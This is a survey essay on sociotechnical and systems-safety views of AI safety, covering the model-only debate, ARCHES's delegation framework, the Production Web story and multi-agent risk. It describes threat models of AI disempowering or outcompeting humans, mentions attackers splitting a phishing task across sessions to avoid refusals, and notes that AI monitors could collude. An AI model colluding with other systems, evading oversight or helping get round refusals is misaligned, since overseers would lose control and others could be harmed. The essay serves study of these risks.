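# Sociotechnical and systems-safety approaches within AI safety research

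## What a model-only view of AI safety is

AI safety is the research field that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. In much of this work, researchers study one AI model at a time. They test it for dangerous abilities, retrain it to behave better, or trace its internal computations. Some people in the field argue that studying single models can never settle whether AI is safe, because harm also depends on users, the organisations that run the technology, institutions and other AI systems. Their approaches include *sociotechnical* research, which studies a technology together with the people and rules around it, and *systems safety*, an engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system and its controls.

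Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use phishing as an example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. A phishing email tricks its reader into giving away a password or installing malicious software. It might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to open a link, and her manager might send the same words. The damage comes from the web page behind the link, and a language model asked to draft the email has no access to that page. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also end its legitimate uses in marketing.

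### Models, systems and alignment

Here, a *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An *AI system* is the model plus the components used to deploy it, such as an interface, the developer's standing instructions, input and output filters, and tools the model can operate. A *sociotechnical system* also includes the people, organisations and rules that determine what the technology does in practice. Scholars in Science and Technology Studies, the social study of how people make and use technology, use the term for any such combination of technical and social parts. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the mobile phone, which looks self-contained but cannot make calls without chargers, network companies, regulators and standards bodies.

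*Alignment* has no settled meaning. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) treats it as the question of whether an AI agent's programmed objective matches that of the relevant people, or of humanity as a whole. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a November 2023 meeting at Stanford where speakers disputed that framing. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected that there is no single set of human desires for a machine to match, and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed that AI should conform to the norms of communities instead. On some definitions, a model that does exactly what its user wants is aligned even if the user is a fraudster.

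The *model-only view* is the assumption that researchers can establish an AI system's safety by examining and correcting the model itself, apart from its use. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumption pervasive and say that people who hold it rarely state it because it seems obvious to them. They infer it from what companies and policymakers do. Companies invest in red teaming, which means attacking their own models before release to find faults, and policymakers look for an amount of training computation above which a model is dangerous enough to regulate. Explicit statements of the view are harder to find. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying of alignment, "that's a technical problem," but a person can believe that and still think safety requires much more than alignment. The model-only view is probably more a working habit than a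 doctrine that people defend.

### The charge of technical solutionism

*Technical solutionism* is critics' name for the habit of treating a social or political problem as if a technical fix would settle it. The most careful version of this criticism began outside AI safety, in research on fair machine learning, which builds mathematical criteria of fairness into algorithms. Selbst and colleagues describe five "abstraction traps" that designers can fall into when they consider only the software and leave out its surroundings.

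The main example in "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" is the risk score that some American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A developer might guarantee that, with given cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity stays below some percentage. The guarantee covers only the scores, but a judge decides who goes to jail. If she follows the scores only some of the time, she has in effect moved the cut-offs, and the true disparity may exceed the guaranteed limit. If she overrides them more often for one group, the guarantee may be useless. This is the framing trap, a failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters.

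A designer falls into the portability trap by moving a tool from one court to another where local concerns differ. In the formalism trap, the designer expects a formula to define fairness, although fairness in law depends partly on procedure. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people already working in the court. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a company's intrusion, and they may come to favour whichever purpose of punishment is easiest to quantify. Finally, in the solutionism trap, the designer starts from the technology and so never considers whether to build it.

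In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, Seth Lazar of the Australian National University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They claimed that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They also noted that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

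The traps don't support that "only". They show how a guarantee about a model can fail once people act on its output, but not that work on models achieves little. Selbst and colleagues even praise most of the individual papers in the field they criticise. Their argument also applies only partly to safety. They treat fairness as a property of institutions such as courts, so they consider it a category error to call an algorithm fair. But a model that pursued harmful aims of its own wherever it was installed could much more plainly be called unsafe. Studying the model makes most sense for this risk, which is the subject of a large part of the safety literature.

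Some AI safety researchers nonetheless accept this criticism. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* builds on both papers and proposes to extend safety work to AI systems embedded in larger social systems. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper attributes the model-only view to the field's make-up, arguing that technical people trained on well-posed technical problems looked for more of them. He adds that AI companies benefit from presenting catastrophic risk as an alignment problem. This may explain why the view persists, but a separate argument is needed to show that it is mistaken.

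### Is safety a property of models?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output does harm depends on how someone uses it, and an adversary controls how much the model is told about that use. The model therefore lacks the information it needs to decide correctly. If it is trained harder to refuse, it still helps some attackers and also turns away innocent users.

They also apply the argument to biological weapons and disinformation. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a developer could guarantee that a model never helped only by making it refuse all bioengineering questions. They also held that the dangerous information was already easy to find and that the laboratory work was the hard part. That judgment dates from early 2024 and needs checking against each new generation of models, but the argument about general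 questions doesn't depend on it. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading posts did 50 times more than false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could therefore use a truthful model to summarise news stories and add the misleading frame himself.

They propose putting most defences where attackers use a model's outputs, which is where email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already work. They also see promise in developers' monitoring of accounts, because hundreds of queries from one user give an analyst far more information than a model has when it evaluates a single request.

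The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking (a model finding a way to score well without doing the task). They exempt content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say that red teaming and alignment have some use.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either do not help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because a safety measure can be worth building into a model even if safety does not depend wholly on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in a note on sexual images made without the subject's consent. A model cannot tell whether the subject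 consented, yet they think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes, because refusing every nude prevents far fewer legitimate uses than refusing every email. The remaining question is how much legitimate use each measure would prevent, and O'Keefe seems right that this has to be judged case by case.

The argument also depends on the model having little context. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine an AI that scans social media profiles, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, steals the data and covers its tracks. Such an agent would have most of the missing context, so training it to refuse would be less futile. Attackers could respond by splitting the job across several sessions, so that no single session shows the whole attack.

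### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, people usually sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both perspectives consider only the last step in the causal chain leading to harm. They added a third perspective, *structure*, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape how people use a technology and are themselves shaped by it.

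Their historical example is the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence if it helped one state track another's hidden missiles. The state being tracked would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the war that followed might involve no AI.

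Structure can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision software, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

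Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a better-intentioned user would have removed most of the danger, the accident or misuse perspective is enough. If somebody else would soon have done the same thing, the problem is structural, as in an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope matters more than which skier sets it off.

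The Uber crash fits two of the headings, and later writers disagree about how to apply them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at risks, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger is "structural". David Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* criticises the older two-way split. In the discussion under it, the safety researcher Rohin Shah uses "structural" more narrowly, for cases where the fault lay in the structure and no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That definition would exclude the Uber crash. The third heading has also become a list of topics. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises an expert report that divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", and places job losses, market concentration,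 environmental damage and privacy under the last.

### Three ways of widening the view

Critics of the model-only view differ on what to study instead, and some want to study the setting in which a model is used. *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on diagnoses that humans had already made. An engineer could have fixed this flaw within the model, but it came to light only through the tool's use in hospitals.

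Other researchers study the organisations in control, including who is allowed to switch off a brake, who is told about it, and who can object. The main systems-safety tools for this are STAMP, which models accidents as failures of control, and STPA, a hazard analysis method based on STAMP.

The widest view includes many actors and society at large. In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) imagine an AI that correctly forecasts, five years ahead, a 20 per cent fall in maize yields in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. The direct loss is 2 per cent of global supply, but growers who see the forecast may hoard, prices may jump, and people far away may go hungry as a result. Krueger argues in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that partial success at alignment could also increase danger. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned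 system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy. A developer who stands to make a billion dollars at a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone would then keep the profit while everyone bears the risk. Both are thought experiments, and neither includes a measurement of how often such things happen.

One argument for including more people comes from technical safety research. Valenzuela and Harding recount a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose a person cares about several independent features of the world, and a machine optimises a proxy that covers only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine eventually makes things arbitrarily bad for her, because it keeps reducing the missing features to increase the others. If each feature matters to a different person, anyone the developers leave out ends up worse off than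 before, rather than merely missing the benefits. The proof assumes the features are independent, and members of the workshop audience doubted that this is true of real systems.

### Who counts as inside the field

Some of these authors are safety researchers and some are their critics, but the field has never agreed on a definition of AI safety that would separate the two groups. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) identify three conceptions in use. The Safety Conception includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception includes only or mainly work on catastrophes from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes work that applies the methods of safety engineering. They defend the first, partly because it explains what philosophical work on power-seeking machines and statistical work on detecting anomalies have in common.

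A practical test could count a work as AI safety research if it aims at AI safety and is tied to the AI safety community by at least one of its authors' institutions, its venue or its funding. At the Stanford workshop, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described that community in similar terms. She said its members publish on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and work at AI companies or at nonprofits funded by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving and careers to where they do most good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes a separate world in which newcomers can train, find funding and publish their own work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe qualify easily under this test, since Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and they thank OpenAI and that institute for support. Casper qualifies through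 the Alignment Forum. Selbst and colleagues don't qualify, because they wrote about fairness for a fairness conference.

Laura Weidinger and her colleagues at Google DeepMind are hard to classify. Their framework for evaluating AI systems in three layers (the system alone, people using it, and the society around it) is among the best-known sociotechnical works from an AI company. They qualify as safety researchers because they call the framework an approach to safety, take inspiration from systems safety, and work for one of the laboratories that Ahmed names as a source of safety research. Yet the harms they list include bias, toxic language, misinformation and loss of privacy, which are staple subjects of AI ethics, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that safety researchers often treat such subjects as marginal or foreign. Weidinger and her colleagues themselves write of two research communities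 whose work they hope to coordinate. Their employer places them in safety, although their subjects fit at least as well in ethics. Funding doesn't help classify them, because a rule that required effective altruist grants would exclude them together with DeepMind's own alignment researchers.

The choice between a narrow and a wide definition of AI safety can largely determine any estimate of how representative sociotechnical work is. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 papers on catastrophic risk, 50 of them sociotechnical, and 1,000 on ethics topics, 400 of them sociotechnical. The sociotechnical share is 5 per cent if AI safety covers only catastrophic risk, and 22.5 per cent (450 out of 2,000) if it also covers ethics topics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide definition, but that doesn't settle which figure to report, because they ask which concept of AI safety would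 be best to have, and they find that many in the field use a narrower one.

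## ARCHES and the case for planning for many people and many AI systems

Much technical safety research is about how one person can get one AI system to do what she wants. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that this is only the first of several problems, because a powerful system will soon have many owners, copies and rivals. Andrew Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger was at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already took human extinction seriously and wanted technical problems to work on.

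ARCHES has 29 research directions. For each one, the two authors describe how it might help prevent a catastrophe, point to existing work, and consider how it might backfire. They do not rank the directions or argue that extinction is likely. They focused on extinction rather than a vaguer idea of catastrophe because people can more easily agree on what extinction means and that it would be bad. They thought no AI system in use in 2020 could cause extinction.

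### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wanted a definition of dangerous AI that did not depend on human-level intelligence or on a machine having its own goals. They call an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as significantly as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The transformation must also be one that no group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try. The technology would still be prepotent if people could change the form of the transformation but not stop or reverse it.

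Intelligence is not essential to prepotence. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it, by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI that copied itself and consumed resources faster than governments could react would pose a similar problem. The other two routes to prepotence that Critch and Krueger describe are outperforming the world's scientists and engineers, and manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources.

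ARCHES also defines an AI system broadly, as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same makers. An economy of machines could therefore be prepotent even if no single machine in it was. Someone who tested each machine separately could miss the danger, and ARCHES differs from the model-only view on this point.

A prepotent technology might still leave humans alive, and Critch and Krueger call it misaligned only if humanity could not survive it. Most alignment researchers use the word much more broadly. Critch and Krueger think that a prepotent technology deployed carelessly would probably be misaligned in this sense, because it would change the Earth unstoppably and most possible states of the Earth would kill us. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, drinkable water and complex food, while machines can already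 run under the sea and on Mars.

Critch and Krueger call this reasoning the Human Fragility Argument. It treats the outcome as something like a random draw from possible Earths, but developers who wanted to survive would not choose at random. They accept that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and they leave open how much would be enough. The argument is therefore a good reason not to deploy such a technology carelessly, but it gives no estimate of the danger if developers are careful.

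### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI systems as *delegation*, in which people hand machines a task they want done. They prefer this word to "alignment" because it extends more easily to groups. If ten people each have an AI system, "aligned" could mean that each system serves its own user or that the ten systems together serve everyone, and these two goals can conflict.

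ARCHES distinguishes four kinds of delegation by the number of human stakeholders, which comes first in each name, and the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one person or institution uses one system. In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder uses several systems. Multi/single delegation involves several stakeholders and one system, and multi/multi delegation involves several of each. An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is united enough for a system to treat it as one person. Systems count as separate if much more information flows within each of them than between them. Both tests leave room for judgment. For example, a software company might treat a hospital as a single customer, while the people configuring the software have to deal with several departments that disagree.

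People need three abilities to delegate safely to an AI system. *Comprehension* is understanding how the system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is conveying what it should do. *Control* is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down.

A hospital can illustrate all four kinds of delegation. In single/single delegation, one manager uses one AI assistant to book the operating theatres. She needs to understand why it moved a hip replacement from Tuesday to Friday (comprehension). She also needs to tell it what she wants (instruction), which is harder than it looks. If she asks for a shorter waiting list, it may book dozens of quick cataract operations and leave a long heart operation until last. And if it starts booking two patients into the same theatre at the same time, she has to be able to switch it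 off and go back to her spreadsheet (control).

The manager then adds a second system to plan nurses' shifts and a third to assign beds. The theatre system opens Saturday sessions to shorten the queue, while the shift system cuts weekend hours to save on overtime. Patients arrive on Saturday and find no nurses, although each system has done the job she gave it. Switching the systems off is also harder now. Critch and Krueger point out that one doctor can take a sick day fairly safely, but a hospital's doctors cannot all safely do so at once. Shutting down all the systems at once may likewise be dangerous, even if shutting down one is safe. Shutting down only some of them can also be dangerous, as it would be if pilots kept taking off during an air traffic controllers' strike.

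Suppose instead that the hospital has only one assistant, but surgeons, nurses and accountants all have a say in what it does. The surgeons want urgent cases first, the accountants want the operations that pay best, and the nurses want predictable shifts. Making the assistant more obedient does not help until they settle whom it should obey. They also need a rule for shutting it down. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems might require everyone's consent to a shutdown, while others might let any one stakeholder order it.

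In the multi/multi case, every hospital has its own assistant and every patient has a booking agent. Suppose two hospitals have fifty slots each and a hundred patients need an operation. A diligent agent books its patient into both hospitals, planning to cancel one slot later. If all the agents do this, the fifty fastest take all hundred slots and the other fifty patients find nothing free. The hospitals' assistants then start overbooking to allow for cancellations, and on some days too many patients turn up. Each system has served its own patient or hospital. A manager could not fix this by improving her own assistant, because the problem comes from how all the systems respond to one another.

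### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger expect powerful AI to move from the first of these situations towards the last, which they call the *multiplicity thesis*. They think that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will probably be incentives for other people to share control of it or for someone to replicate it.

ARCHES describes four ways in which a situation with one powerful AI system can grow to include more people (the first two) or more systems (the last two). Outsiders will want a share of control because the system can affect so much. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the question. They can also make money by selling copies. Rival research groups that have seen what the system can do will have intellectual and commercial reasons to build their own.

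These are claims about incentives, which a government could try to resist by restricting copies or keeping a system secret. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the vast cost of training a model over millions of copies. A company that ran only one copy would give up most of the return on its investment.

The thesis matters because a company might release a breakthrough in single/single delegation before researchers had finished studying the harder kinds. Thousands of customers would then own powerful systems that nobody had designed to interact, which could cause harm. The same breakthrough would help those researchers, who could build on it, so Critch and Krueger separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Krueger makes a similar argument that partial success at alignment makes untrustworthy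 systems profitable.

### Two tiers of risk

Critch and Krueger divide the ways people might come to deploy an AI that humanity could not survive into two tiers. Tier 1 contains the deployments themselves, in five types that differ in the developers' role. In the first, uncoordinated development, no single team is mainly responsible. In the other four, one team is. The team may fail to recognise that the technology is prepotent, or fail to recognise that it is misaligned, or the technology may be deployed against the team's wishes, for instance through theft. In the fifth type, the team knowingly releases a deadly technology, perhaps out of indifference or malice, or because somebody has talked it into a confused moral theory.

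Uncoordinated development is the type that a check on a single system would most easily miss. Suppose one group's system manages machine-learning experiments online but lacks some key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The first group's system finds the algorithm, uses it, and becomes prepotent. Each group might have tested its own work beforehand and found nothing alarming.

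Tier 2 contains social conditions that make those deployments more likely. Critch and Krueger give four and do not claim that the list is complete:

- **Development races.** Competing teams spend less on safety in order to get ahead, even if they understand the danger.
- **Economic displacement.** Autonomous companies replace human ones, first perhaps in finance and manufacturing and later in mining or forestry, until they can supply one another without people. Humans then have nothing to trade for their own preservation. The gradual disempowerment argument later developed a similar concern.
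- **Enfeeblement.** People become physically or mentally weaker as machines take over their tasks, and may then mismanage the hazardous technologies they inherit. Critch and Krueger suggest watching measures such as literacy, numeracy and attention span for signs of decline.
- **Impaired discussion.** People stop talking sensibly about extinction risk because of false alarms, party politics, secrecy or the subject's association with science fiction.

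The tiers are causally linked. For example, a race leaves a team less time to discover that its system is misaligned and to secure it against theft. A technical audit might catch the misalignment, but the next team in the race would face the same pressure. Critch and Krueger offer no technical research for impaired discussion, but suggest that social science might help.

### How far the agenda leaves the single model behind

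The 29 directions fall unevenly across the four kinds of delegation.

| Kind of delegation | Directions | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 1–12 | 12 | 41% | Making a system's internal workings easier to inspect |
| Single/multi | 13–20 | 8 | 28% | Making messages between machines readable to people |
| Multi/single | 21–25 | 5 | 17% | Finding plans that people who disagree can all accept |
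| Multi/multi | 26–29 | 4 | 14% | Deciding which AI developers need outside oversight |

Seventeen directions (59 per cent) involve more than one person or more than one system, but only nine (31 per cent) involve more than one human stakeholder. ARCHES therefore covers much more than the single model, but it covers groups of AI systems more than it covers society. These counts somewhat understate its breadth, because Critch and Krueger list each direction under the earliest heading to which it contributes. For instance, they list transparency under single/single delegation, although they expect it to help with the other kinds too.

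ARCHES departed from earlier research agendas by directly addressing AI systems that serve several stakeholders. Critch and Krueger compare it with five agendas published between 2014 and 2018 and find that four did not directly address such systems. The fifth, by Stuart Russell and others, touched on the problem in a section about law and ethics.

The nine directions are largely attempts to turn political problems into mathematical or engineering ones. One aims to help the overseers of an AI system resolve disagreements over facts. It builds on a theorem by Robert Aumann: if two ideally rational people start from the same beliefs, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on, then their estimates must be equal. Scott Aaronson later showed that such people could get within a margin ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information, which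 is on the order of a hundred bits for a margin of 0.1. The surgeons and accountants in the hospital are unlikely to agree so quickly, because they don't start from the same beliefs and they disagree partly about what they want.

For disagreements of that sort, another research direction is to look for a plan that everyone will accept even though they still disagree. Critch and Russell had studied plans that can't be changed to look better to one stakeholder, judged by her own beliefs, without looking worse to another. Judging plans this way makes compromise possible between people who expect different things to happen. Such a plan can still be unfair, because it may leave one stakeholder with almost nothing if giving her more would make someone else worse off.

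Two of the directions also conflict. A committee that oversees an AI may need to discuss it in private, especially if a member wants to propose shutting it down and fears that it would act to prevent this. But the AI may need to predict how the members would deliberate in order to serve them well. Critch and Krueger include both aims and call reconciling them an interesting problem in itself.

The multi/multi directions include criteria for deciding when outsiders should oversee a research group, such as how much computing power it has. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the search for such thresholds as a symptom of the model-only view. The threshold in ARCHES has a different purpose, which is to trigger registration and audits so that people other than the owners could find out what a system does. Critch and Krueger also warn that research groups might stay just below whatever threshold a regulator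 set, much as drivers tend to travel at about the speed limit.

The last direction concerns which roles humans could keep in an economy full of machines. Critch and Krueger give the example of Alice, a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. To keep up with competitors in Google's rankings, she hands the layout, then the headlines, and finally the writing to a firm that specialises in search engine optimisation. Her role as a writer was unstable, and Critch and Krueger want a theory of stable roles.

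Critch and Krueger borrow the idea of a *program equilibrium*. Two players each submit a computer program to play a game on their behalf, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player, on seeing the other's program, would want to replace their own. Let H be a human, Q an AI system, and P a program that imitates the human. The three form a *human-compatible equilibrium* if P and Q are in program equilibrium and P's play against Q accurately predicts H's. This would give some assurance that nobody has an incentive to replace the human. That assurance depends on how well P imitates H, and Critch and Krueger acknowledge the worry that any program stable enough to qualify might be very unlike a person. The equilibrium also would not guarantee that the human's role is pleasant.

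ARCHES is more cautious than a charge of technical solutionism would suggest. It warns that institutions that govern AI together may collude, slide into groupthink, or become so dependent on one another that one failure spreads. It argues that rival developers should share control of powerful systems so that they have less reason to race, and it recognises that this could conflict with antitrust law. It also recommends learning from aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control, where organisations have run hazardous technology for long periods with few accidents. None of its 29 research directions, however, is a study of how a real organisation uses AI.

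### Would people coordinate in time?

ARCHES describes an optimistic view on which nobody needs to solve the many-person problems in advance, because people who have good single/single systems will coordinate their use by ordinary, non-technical means. The evidence is that humans have coordinated this way before. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol against them 14 years later. A community of engineers with no formal hierarchy also developed the internet's basic protocols and still governs them.

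The pessimistic view is that people would struggle to coordinate without technical preparation. One example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from interactions between competing firms' automated trading systems. The other is the First World War, in which generals' tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas. Critch and Krueger also imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also accelerate.

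Both historical cases are relevant, but neither settles the matter. The ozone treaty shows that rival states can give up a profitable technology if they have years to study the harm and negotiate. The flash crash shows that automated systems can do damage much faster than that, and that society can survive such damage. The people involved in these cases had no AI systems to help them negotiate, and the optimistic view depends partly on how useful such help would be. How quickly harm occurs and whether it can be undone seem to matter more than humanity's general record of cooperation.

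Critch and Krueger make a value judgment without choosing between the two views. They argue that it is wise to think through multi/multi problems before the world needs the answers, because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. This is a persuasive case for doing some of this research, but it does not settle how many researchers should stop working on single systems to do it.

### The Production Web and its critics

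Critch took up that question in two posts on the forum LessWrong, in November 2020 and March 2021. In the second, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he told several versions of a story he called the Production Web, in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause.

In the first version, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make faster and better deals, so other firms have to adopt it too. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and replace their remaining workers, who receive generous pensions. These companies supply the world with abundant cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they have harmed anyone. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing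 it. By the time people are sure, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The machines gradually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

In the second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls such a pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it does not matter much who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and different people lead at different times. It may be easier to persuade the whole group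 to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained that in such cases we learn more from a market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies or unions and where regulation applies, than from the conduct of particular firms. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process on course by eliminating companies that automate too slowly. Critch concludes that people could intervene by giving every AI system strong preferences against harming or sidelining humans, or by reducing the competitive pressure itself. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

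Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the post that the story sounded like ordinary misalignment. He asked why a company would try to maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company, he argued, would also automate, trade quickly and produce a great deal, but it would use the proceeds for what its owners wanted. If oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it as they did to secure electricity. An aligned automated chief executive that saw disaster approaching would discuss it with the board. Christiano also thought that preserving human values would reduce a company's efficiency very little, so competition need not eliminate companies that did so.

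Critch conceded that the companies in his story were imperfectly aligned, and that he should have said more clearly that the catastrophe came from a failure to bargain. But he objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He compared near-perfect alignment to the number 0.9999, which gives a result close to zero when multiplied by itself a million times. The comparison holds only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them.

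His account of why nobody would correct them is more convincing. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly and the directors adjust its aims. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without consulting them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the boards keep meeting, but a company whose board was the only one to do so would be at a disadvantage against faster competitors.

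Another participant suggested that aligned systems would solve this problem. If each owner had an AI that did what she wanted, she could ask it to design a way of cooperating with the others, and even an uncooperative AI would have reason to become cooperative if its rivals might do the same. Critch held that a system that serves its owner well won't necessarily succeed at bargaining with other owners' systems. For example, antitrust law might forbid the agreement that the boards need.

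Christiano's objection succeeds against the story as Critch first told it, where the companies' true objectives are opaque remnants of their early training, a plain case of single/single failure. It is weaker against the version with the board meetings, in which the system follows its instructions and competition makes the instructions worse. The remaining disagreement is largely an empirical one about the cost of oversight, and neither of them had measurements. A company's owners can easily keep regular meetings that cost a thousandth of its revenue, but if the meetings would put the company out of business, then the pressure Critch describes is real, and better alignment alone would not remove it.

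Critch also argued that one more thoughtful researcher would do more good working on bargaining and shared governance than on alignment, because large technology companies want products that do what customers ask and will pay for alignment anyway. This could be true even if alignment is the more important problem. But the argument holds only if commercial motives will produce the kind of alignment that prevents catastrophes. A company has more reason to fix a fault that annoys customers daily than to look for one that might appear once, years later, in a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

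### From delegation to multi-agent risk

Critch returned to classifying risks with Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023), short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". They sort risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. These questions resemble the ones about developers in ARCHES, but Critch and Russell also include harms to society short of extinction and call for policy as well as technical solutions. One of their categories, which would include the Production Web, covers harm for which responsibility is so diffuse that nobody in particular is accountable.

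Hammond and colleagues start from the AI systems and their incentives. Their report, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, has dozens of authors from universities, AI companies and safety organisations. They cite ARCHES, among other sources, for the claim that aligning each AI agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They also observe that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. In 2025 they described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, with early uses in financial trading and in advising military commanders.

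They distinguish three failure modes. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, like the hospital systems that scheduled Saturday operations without nurses. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the booking agents that booked two slots for each patient. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as would happen if the assistants of rival hospitals learned to keep prices high. The remedy depends on the setting. Better communication between agents might have prevented the Saturday scheduling failure, but it could make price-fixing easier.

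Seven *risk factors* can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** agents know different things, which can lead to deception or failed bargains.
- **Network effects:** a small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training and competition favour undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
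- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss agreements that would benefit everyone.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents create new openings for attack.

Any factor can contribute to more than one failure, and Hammond and colleagues say that the factors may overlap. Selection pressure most resembles the force behind the Production Web. Emergent agency is similar to the point in ARCHES that a collection of machines can be prepotent even if none of its members is. The report adds case studies and experiments to ideas that ARCHES supported mainly with scenarios. It also applies the same reasoning to alignment research, where many proposals for making AI safer rely on several systems, such as one that monitors another, and could fail if the systems colluded.

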